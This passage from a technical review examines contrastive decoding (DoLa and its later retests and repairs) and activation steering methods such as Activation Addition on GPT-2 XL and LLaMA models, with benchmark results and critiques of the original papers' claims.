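The gains on StrategyQA ranged from 1.0 to 4.0 points. On GSM8K, DoLa slightly lowered the smallest model's accuracy and raised the others' by 1.3 to 2.8 points. These gains are much smaller than those on TruthfulQA, which is unsurprising if the method mainly affects facts, since most of the difficulty in GSM8K is in the arithmetic and reasoning.

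DoLa outperforms contrastive decoding in this comparison partly because the weak model is LLaMA-7B. That model can already reason to some extent, so subtracting its prediction removes some of what the larger model does well. With the smaller weak model that O'Brien and Lewis used, LLaMA-65B reached 56.8% on GSM8K, more than DoLa's 54.0%. Chuang and colleagues also tried smaller weak models, but most did no better than ordinary decoding. DoLa's advantage may be that it doesn't require a search for a suitable weak model.

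FACTOR tests whether a model gives the true continuation of a long passage a higher probability than three false ones. DoLa raised scores on it by 0.2 to 3.7 points. The largest gain was for LLaMA-7B on news articles, from 58.3% to 62.0%, and the smallest was for LLaMA-65B on Wikipedia text, from 72.2% to 72.4%.

GPT-4 compared DoLa's answers to 80 open-ended chat questions with those from ordinary decoding and rated DoLa's higher, most clearly for LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-33B. In a separate rating of grammar and cohesion, DoLa scored higher on the three smaller models and about the same on LLaMA-65B (8.01 against 8.04 out of 10), so the subtraction did not seem to damage the writing.

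GPT-4's ratings of accuracy deserve less weight. LLaMA-33B with DoLa answered that a grain of salt contains 7.025 × 10^25 atoms, which is the number in about 3.4 kilograms of salt. GPT-4 gave this answer 8 out of 10 and called it "more accurate" than the answer from ordinary decoding, which was also wrong and got 4. GPT-4 may have rated the DoLa answer higher because it was longer and had more steps. In another case, GPT-4 marked DoLa down for listing facts about Mars when the question asked about a colonist's daily life there.

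### What it costs

DoLa took between 1.01 and 1.08 times as long per token as ordinary decoding. For LLaMA-7B the time rose from 45.4 to 48.0 milliseconds, and for LLaMA-65B from 321.6 to 324.9. The increase is small because ordinary decoding already computes the early layers' activations. DoLa only has to apply the output head to eight or ten of them and compare the results. This would take longer for a model with a larger vocabulary, which needs a larger output head.

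DoLa also barely increased memory use. Compared with the memory needed to hold LLaMA-7B alone, ordinary decoding used 2.5% more and DoLa used 3.6% more.

### The best layers depend on the task

DoLa chooses the premature layer dynamically, but only within a range that the user must set first. For TruthfulQA, the best range was always the highest one, which was the upper half of the layers in LLaMA-7B and 13B, the top third in 33B and the top quarter in 65B. For FACTOR and GSM8K, it was always the lowest one, which was the lower half in 7B and 13B and layers 0 to 18 in 33B and 65B.

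Chuang and colleagues attribute this to the length of the answers. TruthfulQA's answers are short and consist mostly of key facts, for which late layers provide a useful contrast. Longer answers contain many ordinary words that the model settles early, and subtracting a late layer's prediction could disturb these. Hugging Face's software likewise has a "high" setting for short answers and a "low" one for long answers that involve reasoning. A chatbot that gives both kinds of answer would need a way to choose the setting before it answers.

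The success of the low range is hard to reconcile with the original idea. Chuang and colleagues want the premature layer to contain "plausible but less factual" information. But in the test on news text, layer 0 was the most divergent layer for about three quarters of ordinary tokens. Attention hasn't run at layer 0, so its early-exit prediction depends on the current token alone and will often be implausible.

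Always subtracting layer 0 also worked fairly well on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. LLaMA-7B's MC3 score was 19.2 with ordinary decoding, 30.1 with layer 0 and 32.1 with full DoLa. A scoring error, covered in the next section, inflates both higher scores, but the small gap between them suggests that the choice of layer accounts for only a small part of the gain.

The choice of premature layer can still matter. On FACTOR's news articles, LLaMA-13B's accuracy was 61.1% with ordinary decoding, 53.8% with a randomly chosen premature layer and 62.5% with DoLa. Random layers also did worse than ordinary decoding on the two larger models. On LLaMA-7B, however, they raised accuracy from 58.3% to 60.0%, compared with 62.0% for DoLa.

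A simpler alternative is to find one good layer by trial and error and use it for every token. With the layer chosen on separate validation questions, this method did slightly better than DoLa in most of the tests on TruthfulQA and FACTOR. DoLa did better on StrategyQA at every model size, and on GSM8K at every size except 13B.

The best fixed layer can change from one sample of questions to another. Chuang and colleagues drew two random samples from GSM8K's training questions and tried every candidate layer on LLaMA-7B. Layer 10 was best on one sample and layer 2 on the other, and using layer 10 on the second sample lowered the score. Finding a fixed layer also takes 16 to 40 trial runs, compared with two to four for choosing DoLa's range of layers. Choosing the layer dynamically therefore makes tuning easier more than it improves accuracy, at least on the tests of factual knowledge.

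### Small models and false beliefs

DoLa lowered the accuracy of GPT-2 Medium, a model with 335 million parameters, from 41.0% to 22.2% on FACTOR's news articles, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Chuang and colleagues suspect that a model this small learns too few facts for its layers to differ in the factual knowledge they encode.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its output head, so an early exit at layer 0 mostly returns the input token. Chuang and colleagues excluded layer 0 for this reason when they tested MosaicML's MPT-7B, which also uses one matrix for both. If layer 0 was a candidate layer for GPT-2, this could also explain part of the drop.

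MPT-7B was the only large model outside the LLaMA family in the original experiments. Its combined score on TruthfulQA rose from 26.6 to 46.0, a larger gain than any LLaMA model's, while its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 8.3% to 8.0%. Results from one such model are little evidence that the method works on large language models in general.

Chuang and colleagues also acknowledge that DoLa cannot correct misinformation that a model acquired in training, because it uses no outside source. This limitation is especially relevant to TruthfulQA, because Lin and colleagues designed its questions to bring out falsehoods that are common in the text models learn from. They found that larger models were generally less truthful, probably because they had learned that text better. DoLa can help with such a question if the misconception is already probable in the early layers and the truth gains probability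 later. If the misconception instead gains probability in the late layers, as a fact might, the subtraction makes the false answer more likely.

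## DoLa retested on other models, and attempts to repair it

Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models from seven families: the original LLaMA, Llama 2, Llama 3, Pythia, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen 2. They found a scoring error that had inflated the original multiple-choice results on TruthfulQA. With the error corrected, DoLa still improved LLaMA-7B's scores, but most of the other models gained little or nothing.

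They tested each model on multiple-choice TruthfulQA and the news articles in FACTOR. For each model, they tried four ranges of candidate layers with the original cut-off (α = 0.1), then kept the best range and tried six values of α, from 0, which disables the cut-off, to 0.9. They picked the setting with the highest accuracy on the test questions themselves, which favours DoLa.

### The scoring error

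The model writes nothing in a multiple-choice test. Instead, each possible answer gets a score, the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens:

S(answer) = Σ log p(token)

For MC1, the correct answer needs the highest score. MC2 converts the scores back into probabilities and takes the correct answers' share:

MC2 = (sum of e^S over the correct answers) / (sum of e^S over all the answers)

When Chuang and colleagues scored the multiple-choice answers, they added up DoLa's raw token scores, log p_final − log p_premature, without first applying a softmax over the vocabulary to turn them into probabilities. A raw score is positive whenever the token became more probable between the two layers, so extra tokens could raise an answer's total, and longer answers tended to win. An extra token can't raise a sum of log probabilities, because a log probability is never above zero.

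Suppose every token in two answers has a raw score of 2, which the softmax would turn into a log probability of −1. Without the softmax, a six-token answer scores 12 and beats a four-token answer, which scores 8. With the softmax, they score −6 and −4, so the shorter answer wins. On TruthfulQA, the longest answer is sometimes the correct one, so mistakenly omitting the softmax raised the results.

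Da Silva and colleagues tested how much answer length alone could raise scores. They took the models' ordinary predictions, without contrasting layers, shifted the logits so that all were positive, added 20 to each, and summed them without a softmax. LLaMA-7B's MC2 rose from 41% to 61.5%, almost the same as the 61.8% they measured for DoLa with the scoring error. On nine of the ten models, this method either beat DoLa with the error or came within 1.4 points of it.

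Chuang and colleagues reported that DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's MC2 from 41% to 64%. With the softmax in place, MC2 rises to 52% without a cut-off, the setting that gives the best MC1. With the original cut-off (α = 0.1), MC2 is 44% and MC1 is no higher than with ordinary decoding.

The error doesn't affect text that DoLa generates, because a softmax never changes which token ranks first. The original results on open-ended TruthfulQA, StrategyQA and GSM8K are therefore unaffected.

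### Results on ten models

These are the corrected results in percent, with ordinary decoding on the left of each arrow and DoLa on the right.

| Model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR news |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
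| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

Only LLaMA-7B and Pythia gained much on TruthfulQA, and Pythia's gain is doubtful evidence of better factual accuracy. Pythia did best on TruthfulQA with no cut-off, but without one its accuracy on FACTOR fell from 51% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

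LLaMA-7B's gain on FACTOR remained after the correction, but it depended on the cut-off, α. With α at 0 the model scored 58.8%, barely above the 58.5% for ordinary decoding, and with α at 0.1 it scored 62.5%. Testing the cut-off alone would show how much of this gain depends on the subtraction.

The losses on the Qwen models are less certain than they look. For Qwen 2 72B, the setting with the best MC1 had a poor MC2, but at the original α of 0.1 the MC2 was 60%, only 3 points below ordinary decoding. For Qwen 2 7B, the paper gives two different baselines, 58% in the main results and 49% in the appendix, so DoLa's 51% could be a loss of 7 points or a gain of 2.

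### Right and wrong answers rise together

Da Silva and colleagues think DoLa fails because its main assumption, that factual knowledge builds up gradually over the layers, is wrong for most models. They traced the probabilities of correct and incorrect TruthfulQA answers through the network. Both stayed low through most of the layers and then rose sharply at the same layer.

If an early layer gives two answers the same low probability, subtracting that layer's prediction raises both by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. In the example about Washington's capital, the subtraction worked only because layer 16 gave "Seattle" eight times the probability of "Olympia".

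It is unclear why models differ. One idea was that the late rise comes from the second stage of pretraining that many recent models go through, which uses better data and a lower learning rate. But in OLMo, the only model whose training checkpoints could be examined, the pattern had already appeared after 100 billion tokens, early in the first stage. No link was found to the number of layers, the vocabulary size or other design choices either.

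### Early predictions that are almost uniform

On at least one newer model, the early layer's prediction contains almost no information to subtract. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and measured the entropy of its predictions, which is a measure of how spread out they are:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log V, when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. It averaged 1.37 for the full model and 11.75 for DoLa's early exit. The model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, and the natural logarithm of 128,256 is 11.76, so the early-exit prediction was almost uniform. Natural logarithms also fit Yu and colleagues' example in which the early exit gave each token a probability of roughly 10^−5, since 1/128,256 is about 0.8 × 10^−5.

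Subtracting a uniform prediction does nothing. If p_premature is 1/V for every token, then

score(token) = log p_final(token) − log(1/V) = log p_final(token) + log V

The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax and leaves the original prediction. Only DoLa's cut-off and repetition penalty remain, and the cut-off has no effect under greedy decoding.

In practice, early predictions are slightly uneven, so the subtraction could still change the choice between tokens that are almost equally probable. But the unevenness has little to do with the answer. On average, the early exit's 25 most probable tokens included only 0.43 of the full model's top 25.

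Yu and colleagues measured this on a single model, but the scores from Da Silva and colleagues suggest it also happens on others. With the cut-off disabled, a uniform early prediction should leave MC2 unchanged. In that setting, DoLa's MC2 on Llama 3 8B was 48.84%, the same as with ordinary decoding. On Mistral 7B it was 48.17%, compared with 48.14% for ordinary decoding, and on OLMo it was 39.52%, compared with 39.57%.

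The derivation also helps explain the scoring error. Without the softmax, the term log V stays in the sum once for every token, which adds about 11.8 per token for Llama 3, or about 10.4 for a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary. A completely uninformative early layer could therefore produce a large apparent gain in the same way as the added constant of 20.

DoLa selects the layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's, which makes the problem worse because a flat prediction differs greatly from a confident one. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this rule always selected the lowest available layer, which was layer 16 when the candidates were in the upper half of the model and layer 0 when they were in the lower half.

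### Have middle layers become harder to read?

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, compared models from several generations to see whether a model could save time by stopping at a middle layer. Their measurements also bear on DoLa because they applied the output head to every layer and compared the resulting logits with the final ones.

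They gave each model a score between 0 and 1, which is higher when early layers already resemble the last one. Llama 2 7B scored 0.52, Llama 3 8B 0.46, Gemma 3 0.42 and Qwen2-7B 0.36. In Llama 2 the similarity rose early and smoothly, while in Llama 3 and the Qwen models it stayed fairly low for most of the network and rose steeply near the end. Exceptions to the trend include Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.51, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which had the highest score at 0.59.

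Wei and colleagues then computed each model's final logits in advance and let the model stop at the first layer whose logits were similar enough to them. They set the similarity threshold so that accuracy on MMLU would fall by no more than about 5 points. Llama 2 7B could skip 4.7% of its layers, Llama 3 8B 0.2% and Qwen2-7B none. Qwen3-8B could skip only 0.1% despite its high score, and GPT-OSS-20B could skip 7.3%.

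Training seems to be part of the cause. In checkpoints of Pythia-12B, the middle layers became less similar to the final layer as pretraining went on, and an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B settled its predictions in later layers than the base version. Larger models tended to score higher than smaller ones of the same family.

So middle layers have become harder to read in most newer models. This can't fully explain DoLa's results, because DoLa also gained almost nothing on Llama 2 7B, one of the more readable models. A useful contrast needs an early prediction that is readable and ranks the false answer above the true one, but similarity to the final layer measures only readability.

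### Skipping layers instead of stopping early

Yu and colleagues keep the subtraction but get the weaker prediction by skipping a few middle layers. Their method, PruneCD, still runs all the other layers, including the last ones, which turn the model's internal state into a sharp prediction. To choose which layers to skip, they remove one layer at a time and measure how far the model's MC1 score falls on TruthfulQA validation questions. They then skip the layers whose removal lowers the score most, for example layers 6, 7, 9 and 12.

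The skipped-layer prediction had an average entropy of 2.27, and 15.5 of its top 25 tokens were also in the full model's top 25. It is therefore a degraded version of the final prediction, much like the small model in the original contrastive decoding. These are the results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percent:

| Test | Greedy decoding | DoLa | PruneCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | 37.3 | 52.6 | 79.0 |
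| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 58.6 | 56.7 | 61.7 |
| TriviaQA | 67.0 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| StrategyQA | 75.4 | 73.4 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K | 77.2 | 78.2 | 81.4 |

PruneCD's large gain on open-ended TruthfulQA comes mostly from a change in style. It often made the model write "I have no comment" and then explain why it was unsure. The explanation leads the judges to rate the reply as informative as well as truthful. On TriviaQA, a more direct test of factual recall, the gain was half a point.

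DoLa also raised the open-ended score, even though this model's early-layer predictions are nearly uniform. Truthful answers fell from 88.9% to 79.1% while informative ones rose from 42.0% to 66.5%, which suggests fewer refusals. The repetition penalty may be responsible. The prompt includes "I have no comment", so if the penalty also applies to words in the prompt, it makes that reply less likely.

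The gain on GSM8K is better evidence for PruneCD. It was 4.3 points on the 8-billion-parameter model, 4.6 on the 3-billion version and 3.2 on the 1-billion version. Yu and colleagues had tuned the settings for each test, but when they used the same settings throughout, the gains were still 4.3, 3.5 and 2.1 points.

All three of these models are from the Llama 3 family. The only other model was Mistral-7B-Instruct, where GSM8K rose from 51.6% to 54.1% but MC2 fell from 65.1% to 60.4%. PruneCD generated 33.7 tokens per second, compared with 35.8 for greedy decoding and 30.8 for DoLa. It reaches this speed by running both versions of the model side by side, which would probably slow generation more on a server already processing many requests.

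### Using the change across all layers

*SLED* (2024) uses every layer instead of choosing one. It compares the final logits with those of the earlier layers to estimate which tokens the network as a whole supports, then moves the final logits a small step towards that estimate:

new logit(token) = logit_final(token) + s × [p_estimate(token) − p_final(token)]

The step size s limits how far the output can move, so a poor estimate does less damage than a full subtraction could.

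Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers*, give the example of someone buying six toys at 10 tokens each with 10% off. After "6 x 10", the model's final layer predicts "=", which leads to the wrong answer, 60. Many middle layers predict another "x", which leads to "6 x 10 x 0.9 = 54". SLED raises the probability of "x" because the middle layers support it. DoLa could lower it, because it reduces the scores of tokens that were already likely in earlier layers. The two methods use middle-layer predictions in nearly opposite ways, and either could be right for a given token.

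SLED has had the broadest testing of these repairs. The original experiments covered Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and mixture-of-experts models, with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters. Rashtchian and Juan, Google researchers who helped develop SLED, added tests on Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and Mistral. They report accuracy up to 16% higher than both ordinary decoding and DoLa on two difficult datasets, with decoding about 4% slower than DoLa.

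Other researchers found SLED less easy to use. They had to upgrade it for the latest models, with help from the original team, and search for good values of two settings for each model, according to *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025).

Das, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that a model's predictions may still be changing at the final layer. They look at the most probable tokens and keep those whose probability rises or falls steadily over the last layers. They then fit a straight line to each token's probability across those layers and extend it, usually five layers past the end of the network.

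In LLaMA-33B, for instance, they fit the line to layers 51 to 60 and extend it to an imaginary layer 65. If one token's probability rises steadily from 0.31 to 0.40 over those layers, the line puts it at 0.45 at layer 65. If another token's probability falls steadily from 0.51 to 0.42, its line puts it at 0.37, so the first token overtakes it. The method then subtracts an early layer's prediction, as DoLa does.

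Compared with DoLa, this raised the combined score on open-ended TruthfulQA by 1.2 to 2.4 points and accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 2.9 points. The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret because they are compared with DoLa's original, inflated scores. Das and colleagues also chose by hand, for each dataset, whether to subtract the layer with the lowest or the highest entropy. On LLaMA-7B, the wrong choice lowered MC1 from 36.1% to 30.2%. They tested only the first LLaMA family, on which DoLa already worked.

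*DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) also uses linear regression on how logits change from layer to layer. It reports gains of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA, 8.1% on StrategyQA and 7.3% on GSM8K.

### Tests from 2026

In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) keep DoLa's subtraction but choose the early layer by its attention instead of its prediction. One of their rules picks the layer whose attention is concentrated on the fewest tokens. On LLaMA-7B, MC2 was 40.4% with ordinary decoding, 56.5% with DoLa and 62.8% with this rule. DoLa chose layer 16 more than 80% of the time, while this rule mostly chose layers between 22 and 30.

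The choice of rule made almost no difference on Mistral-7B. DoLa and the three attention rules all scored between 56.3% and 56.4%, compared with 48.0% for ordinary decoding. This would happen if every candidate layer gave a nearly uniform prediction, because it wouldn't matter which one the method subtracted. In that case, the 8-point gain must come from the cut-off or the scoring. Sakai and colleagues say they follow the original DoLa evaluation, so their scores may include the length bias.

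Their main results cover LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral, with further tests on Llama 3 models, Gemma 2 and Microsoft's Phi-2. On FACTOR the differences from DoLa were mostly small. For LLaMA-65B on Wikipedia text, DoLa and all three attention rules did worse than ordinary decoding.

A benchmark average can hide how many correct answers a method turns wrong. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) counted gains and losses separately, testing 24 layer-contrast settings on 200 questions that a model had confidently got wrong and 200 that it had confidently got right. Among the settings that preserved at least 97% of the correct answers, the best corrected only 2 to 4 more answers than they turned wrong.

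Stronger subtraction did far more damage. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, one setting preserved only 1% of the correct answers. *The Alignment Paradox* argues that this happens because middle layers contain little usable information about rare facts, so subtracting their predictions mainly adds noise. Yu and colleagues found something similar.

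## Activation Addition: steering GPT-2 XL with one pair of prompts

Unlike DoLa, Activation Addition changes a model's activations. It uses a steering vector made from a single contrast pair, which can be as short as the words "Love" and "Hate". Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Activation Addition*, using GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2.

### Learned steering vectors

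Steering vectors already existed, but researchers had to train them. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, looked for a vector z that would make the smallest GPT-2 produce a chosen sentence. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted only z, to maximise the total log probability of the sentence's tokens:

Σ log p(token | earlier tokens, z)

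The adjustment uses gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each number in z would affect the total, moves every number slightly in the direction that improves the total, and repeats. Subramani and colleagues tried adding the vector in several places, including at the embedding, after the attention or MLP part of a layer, and just before the output head. The vectors could make the model reproduce their target sentences almost perfectly.

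Each vector is specific to one sentence, so every new sentence requires another training run. Activation Addition replaces this training with ordinary runs of the model on two prompts. It requires no labelled data, and Turner and colleagues found most of their example prompt pairs within minutes.

Because Activation Addition needs no training, its successes are also better evidence of how the model works. Gradient descent can find a vector that produces the target text even if that vector is unlike anything the model computes by itself. If a plain difference between two activations changes the output in the expected way, the model probably already uses that direction, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts. But the calculation doesn't test whether the vector works, so the user has to try it.

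### How the method works

Suppose a user wants a more loving continuation of "I hate you because".

1. Choose a positive prompt, "Love", and a negative one, "Hate".
2. Add spaces to the end of the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps "Love" whole but splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate", so "Love" needs one space.
3. Run the model on both prompts and record the activations that enter a chosen layer, in this case layer 6.
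4. Subtract the negative prompt's activations from the positive prompt's, one position at a time.
5. Multiply the differences by the multiplier, which the paper calls the injection coefficient. Here it is 5.
6. Run the model on the user's prompt as far as layer 6, add the result to the activations of the first tokens, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

In the last column of this table, each word stands for its activation at layer 6.

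| Position | User's prompt | Positive prompt | Negative prompt | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | start marker | start marker | nothing |
| 1 | I | Love | H | 5 × (Love − H) |
| 2 | hate | space | ate | 5 × (space − ate) |
| 3 | you | – | – | nothing |
| 4 | because | – | – | nothing |

Attention in GPT-2 uses only the current and earlier positions, so the marker at the start of every text has the same activation in both prompts, and the difference there is zero. The "steering vector" is a set of vectors, one for each remaining position.

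The model predicts the next word from the activation of "because", which the method doesn't change directly. The vector affects the prediction through the later layers' attention to "I" and "hate". Adding the vector later in the prompt steers more strongly, but changing the last token's activation makes the output ungrammatical. For example, when a wedding vector was added to the last word of "I went up to my friend and said", the most likely next words included "party" and "ceremony".

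In the paper's opening example, the unmodified model continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the love vector, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". This was the most striking of 30 attempts, and most of the other published examples were the best of three.

Another example used "Bush did 9/11 because" as the positive prompt and spaces as the negative one, at layer 23 with a multiplier of 1. Without steering, GPT-2 XL completed "Barack Obama was born in" with "Hawaii on August 4, 1961". With steering, it answered "a secret CIA prison".

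These are large changes to the activations. For "Anger" minus "Calm" at layer 20, the difference is about as long as the activation it is added to, and the multiplier that worked was 10. Turner and colleagues estimate that at this multiplier, the vector makes up about 90% of the activation at the altered positions. But size alone does not explain the effect. A random vector with the same length as the anger vector at a multiplier of 1 had little visible effect on the text, even though it shifted the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did.

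### Why subtracting a second prompt helps

An activation for "Love" contains a lot that has nothing to do with love. Some of it is common to almost all activations, and some comes from the prompt being a single capitalised word. The activation for "Hate" shares much of this, so subtracting it removes the shared part.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, the first for everything the prompts share and the second for love versus hate. "Love" gives (10, 1), "Hate" gives (10, −1), and a token in the user's prompt also has (10, −1). Adding five times "Love" to that token gives (60, 4), while adding five times the difference, (0, 2), gives (10, 9). Layer normalisation rescales the vector before the next layer uses it, so the ratio of the two numbers matters more than their size. Subtracting "Hate" from "Love" first raises the second number from 7% of the first to 90%.

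Real activations do have a large shared part. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) reports that they are typically offset from zero in a consistent direction, and suggests that subtracting an opposite prompt may work partly by removing this offset. Its own method subtracts the offset explicitly, so it can steer towards behaviours with no obvious opposite. The method improved steering of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, at the best layer but not at every layer. How lopsided a layer's activations were didn't seem to predict whether the method helped there, so the offset is probably not the whole explanation.

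Turner and colleagues found that adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" was less effective. In their one example, at layer 10 with a multiplier of 3, the model still continued "I hate you because" with "you're a jerk". A single completion is only weak evidence for the choice of a second prompt. A blank second prompt can be enough for some topics, and most of the measurements below use the vector for "weddings" minus a space.

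### Tests with the wedding vector

The first test measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token))

The sum covers the N tokens of the text. A model that gave each of these tokens a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. Lower perplexity means better predictions. A vector that makes a model favour weddings should lower perplexity on texts about weddings. If it also damages the model, perplexity on other texts should rise.

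Turner and colleagues sampled 300,000 documents from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Half of the documents contained at least one wedding-related word, such as "bride" or "honeymoon". The researchers added the vector at layer 16 with a multiplier of 1 and grouped the documents by their share of wedding words. The steered model's predictions improved more, relative to the original model's, on documents with a larger share of these words.

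To see which words were responsible, they compared the probabilities of individual tokens in 500 documents. On average, the vector multiplied the probability of "bride" by about 5, "wedding" by 2.8 and "married" by 2.4. The largest average decrease was about 30%, for "Image". The vector also made two tokens unrelated to weddings, "OG" and "08", at least twice as likely.

Adding the vector has a different effect from adding a word to the prompt. Putting "weddings" at the start of each sentence lowered perplexity on wedding-related sentences but raised it on unrelated ones, which the vector left almost unchanged. This is not a fair test of the vector against prompting, though, since a sensible prompt would ask the model to write about weddings.

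A test of the anger vector is also evidence against the extra-word explanation. Turner and colleagues took the difference between the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had run, and added it at layer 20. This made the text little or no angrier. A difference taken just before layer 2 sometimes worked, and one taken at layer 20 worked best, so most of the useful content must come from what the layers compute about the words.

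In the next experiment, Turner and colleagues added the wedding vector at each of the 48 layers in turn, with a multiplier of 1, and generated 200 continuations of "I went up to my friend and said" for each layer. Steering at layer 6 worked best, with more than 90% of continuations containing a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering. They chose this opening because it gives the model a chance to bring up weddings.

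This count does not measure side effects. In a separate perplexity test, adding the vector before layer 9 made unrelated sentences noticeably harder for the model to predict, while adding it at layers 10 to 17 did not. The strongest steering came from layer 6, but the best evidence of few side effects is for layers 10 to 17.

The effect was also smaller on other topics. Turner and colleagues applied one-word vectors to the opening "Did you know that" and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether each continuation was about the intended topic. This is a stricter test than looking for one related word, because it depends on the whole continuation. With a multiplier of 2, the share judged relevant rose by roughly 5 to 20 percentage points for every topic except art.

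To check whether steering made the model lose knowledge, they gave it 29,774 sentences from ConceptNet, a collection of everyday facts, with the last word missing. For "A salad spinner is used to remove", the answer is "water". They recorded how often the right word was among the model's top K predictions, for a range of K. Adding the wedding vector made almost no difference to these results. The test covers only short factual recall, and GPT-2 XL was too weak for a useful test of reasoning.

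### Sentiment and toxicity on OPT and LLaMA-3

A revised version of the paper tested the love vector on two later models, OPT with 6.7 billion parameters and LLaMA-3 with 8 billion. In the toxicity test, the models continued 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, and an automatic classifier scored the results from 0 to 1. In the sentiment test, they continued 1,000 film reviews, and the aim was to reverse each review's sentiment. The last two columns show how often the sentiment was reversed.

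| Model | Toxicity | Negative to positive | Positive to negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 0.134 | 44.5% | 17.5% |
| OPT, steered | 0.112 | 56.4% | 43.2% |
| LLaMA-3 | 0.114 | 41.7% | 13.8% |
| LLaMA-3, steered | 0.108 | 66.9% | 26.8% |

Steering helped in every case, but it reduced LLaMA-3's toxicity by only about 5%. It also made the text less natural. Perplexity, measured by a GPT-3 model, rose from 8.9 to 13.8 for OPT in the toxicity test and by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7 in the sentiment tests.

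Turner and colleagues also compared Activation Addition with other ways of controlling text, including PREADD, which contrasts the output scores from two prompts, much like the methods of Shi and Sanchez. On OPT, Activation Addition produced less toxic text than PREADD (0.112 against 0.122) with far lower perplexity (13.8 against 56.6).

The sentiment results are less favourable than the paper suggests. It claims the best result for turning negative reviews positive, but that result, 66.9%, used LLaMA-3, while the other methods used older models. On OPT, PREADD reached 62.4% and Activation Addition 56.4%. For turning positive reviews negative, the paper names only PREADD as better and points to its poor fluency. But FUDGE, which uses a trained classifier to guide each word, also did better, reaching 53.2% against Activation Addition's 43.2% at nearly the same perplexity.

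A later version of the paper compares the methods on a single LLaMA-3 model and no longer claims the best results. Activation Addition lowered toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.127 to 0.101, but the best method reached 0.090 with hardly any loss of fluency. On posts from /pol/, an online forum known for abusive language, Activation Addition lowered toxicity only from 0.323 to 0.305 and more than doubled perplexity, while the best method reached 0.205.

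### Settings, wording and failed examples

The user has to search for a layer and a multiplier. Turner and colleagues typically used multipliers between 3 and 15, and found that the love vector worked best at layer 6 and the conspiracy vector at layer 23. They could often reuse settings for similar concepts, but they could not predict when a large multiplier would damage the text. One wedding vector at layer 20 made the text incoherent at a multiplier of 100, while the anger vector at the same layer still gave fairly readable text at 2,000.

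With only one pair, accidental features of the wording also end up in the vector. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, but the same words in lower case had little effect, and the size of the vector did not explain the difference. Word position matters too, because the method subtracts activations position by position. In "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly", the word "weddings" is fourth in the first prompt and sixth in the second, so its activations do not simply cancel. This may help explain why subtracting one sentence about weddings from another still steered the model towards weddings.

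Even a successful vector can be imprecise. Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in France" from those for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and added the result at layer 24. In three completions, the steered model directed visitors to the Vatican, Florence and the French Quarter in New Orleans. They also tried to add a rule that the model should follow the word "goose" with a special phrase, but this produced only garbled text.

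Of five examples repeated on LLaMA-13B, the praise and love vectors worked, but those for anger, the Eiffel Tower and avoiding talk of injuries did not. These tests reused the layers and multipliers chosen for GPT-2 XL, so a new search might have made some of the failed vectors work.

Panickssery and colleagues, including Turner, concluded that Activation Addition does not work consistently across behaviours and is not robust to different prompts. Their method instead averages the activation differences from hundreds of prompt pairs.

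## Contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 Chat

Panickssery and colleagues tested contrastive activation addition (CAA) on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. Meta had trained these chatbots partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. Many later papers cite the work as "Rimsky et al." because the 2024 conference version gives the first author's name as Nina Rimsky.

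The vectors changed the models' multiple-choice answers on nearly every behaviour, often by a lot. Their effect on free text was less consistent. Steering against hallucination, one of the most useful applications, also reduced general ability the most.

### From questions to a steering vector

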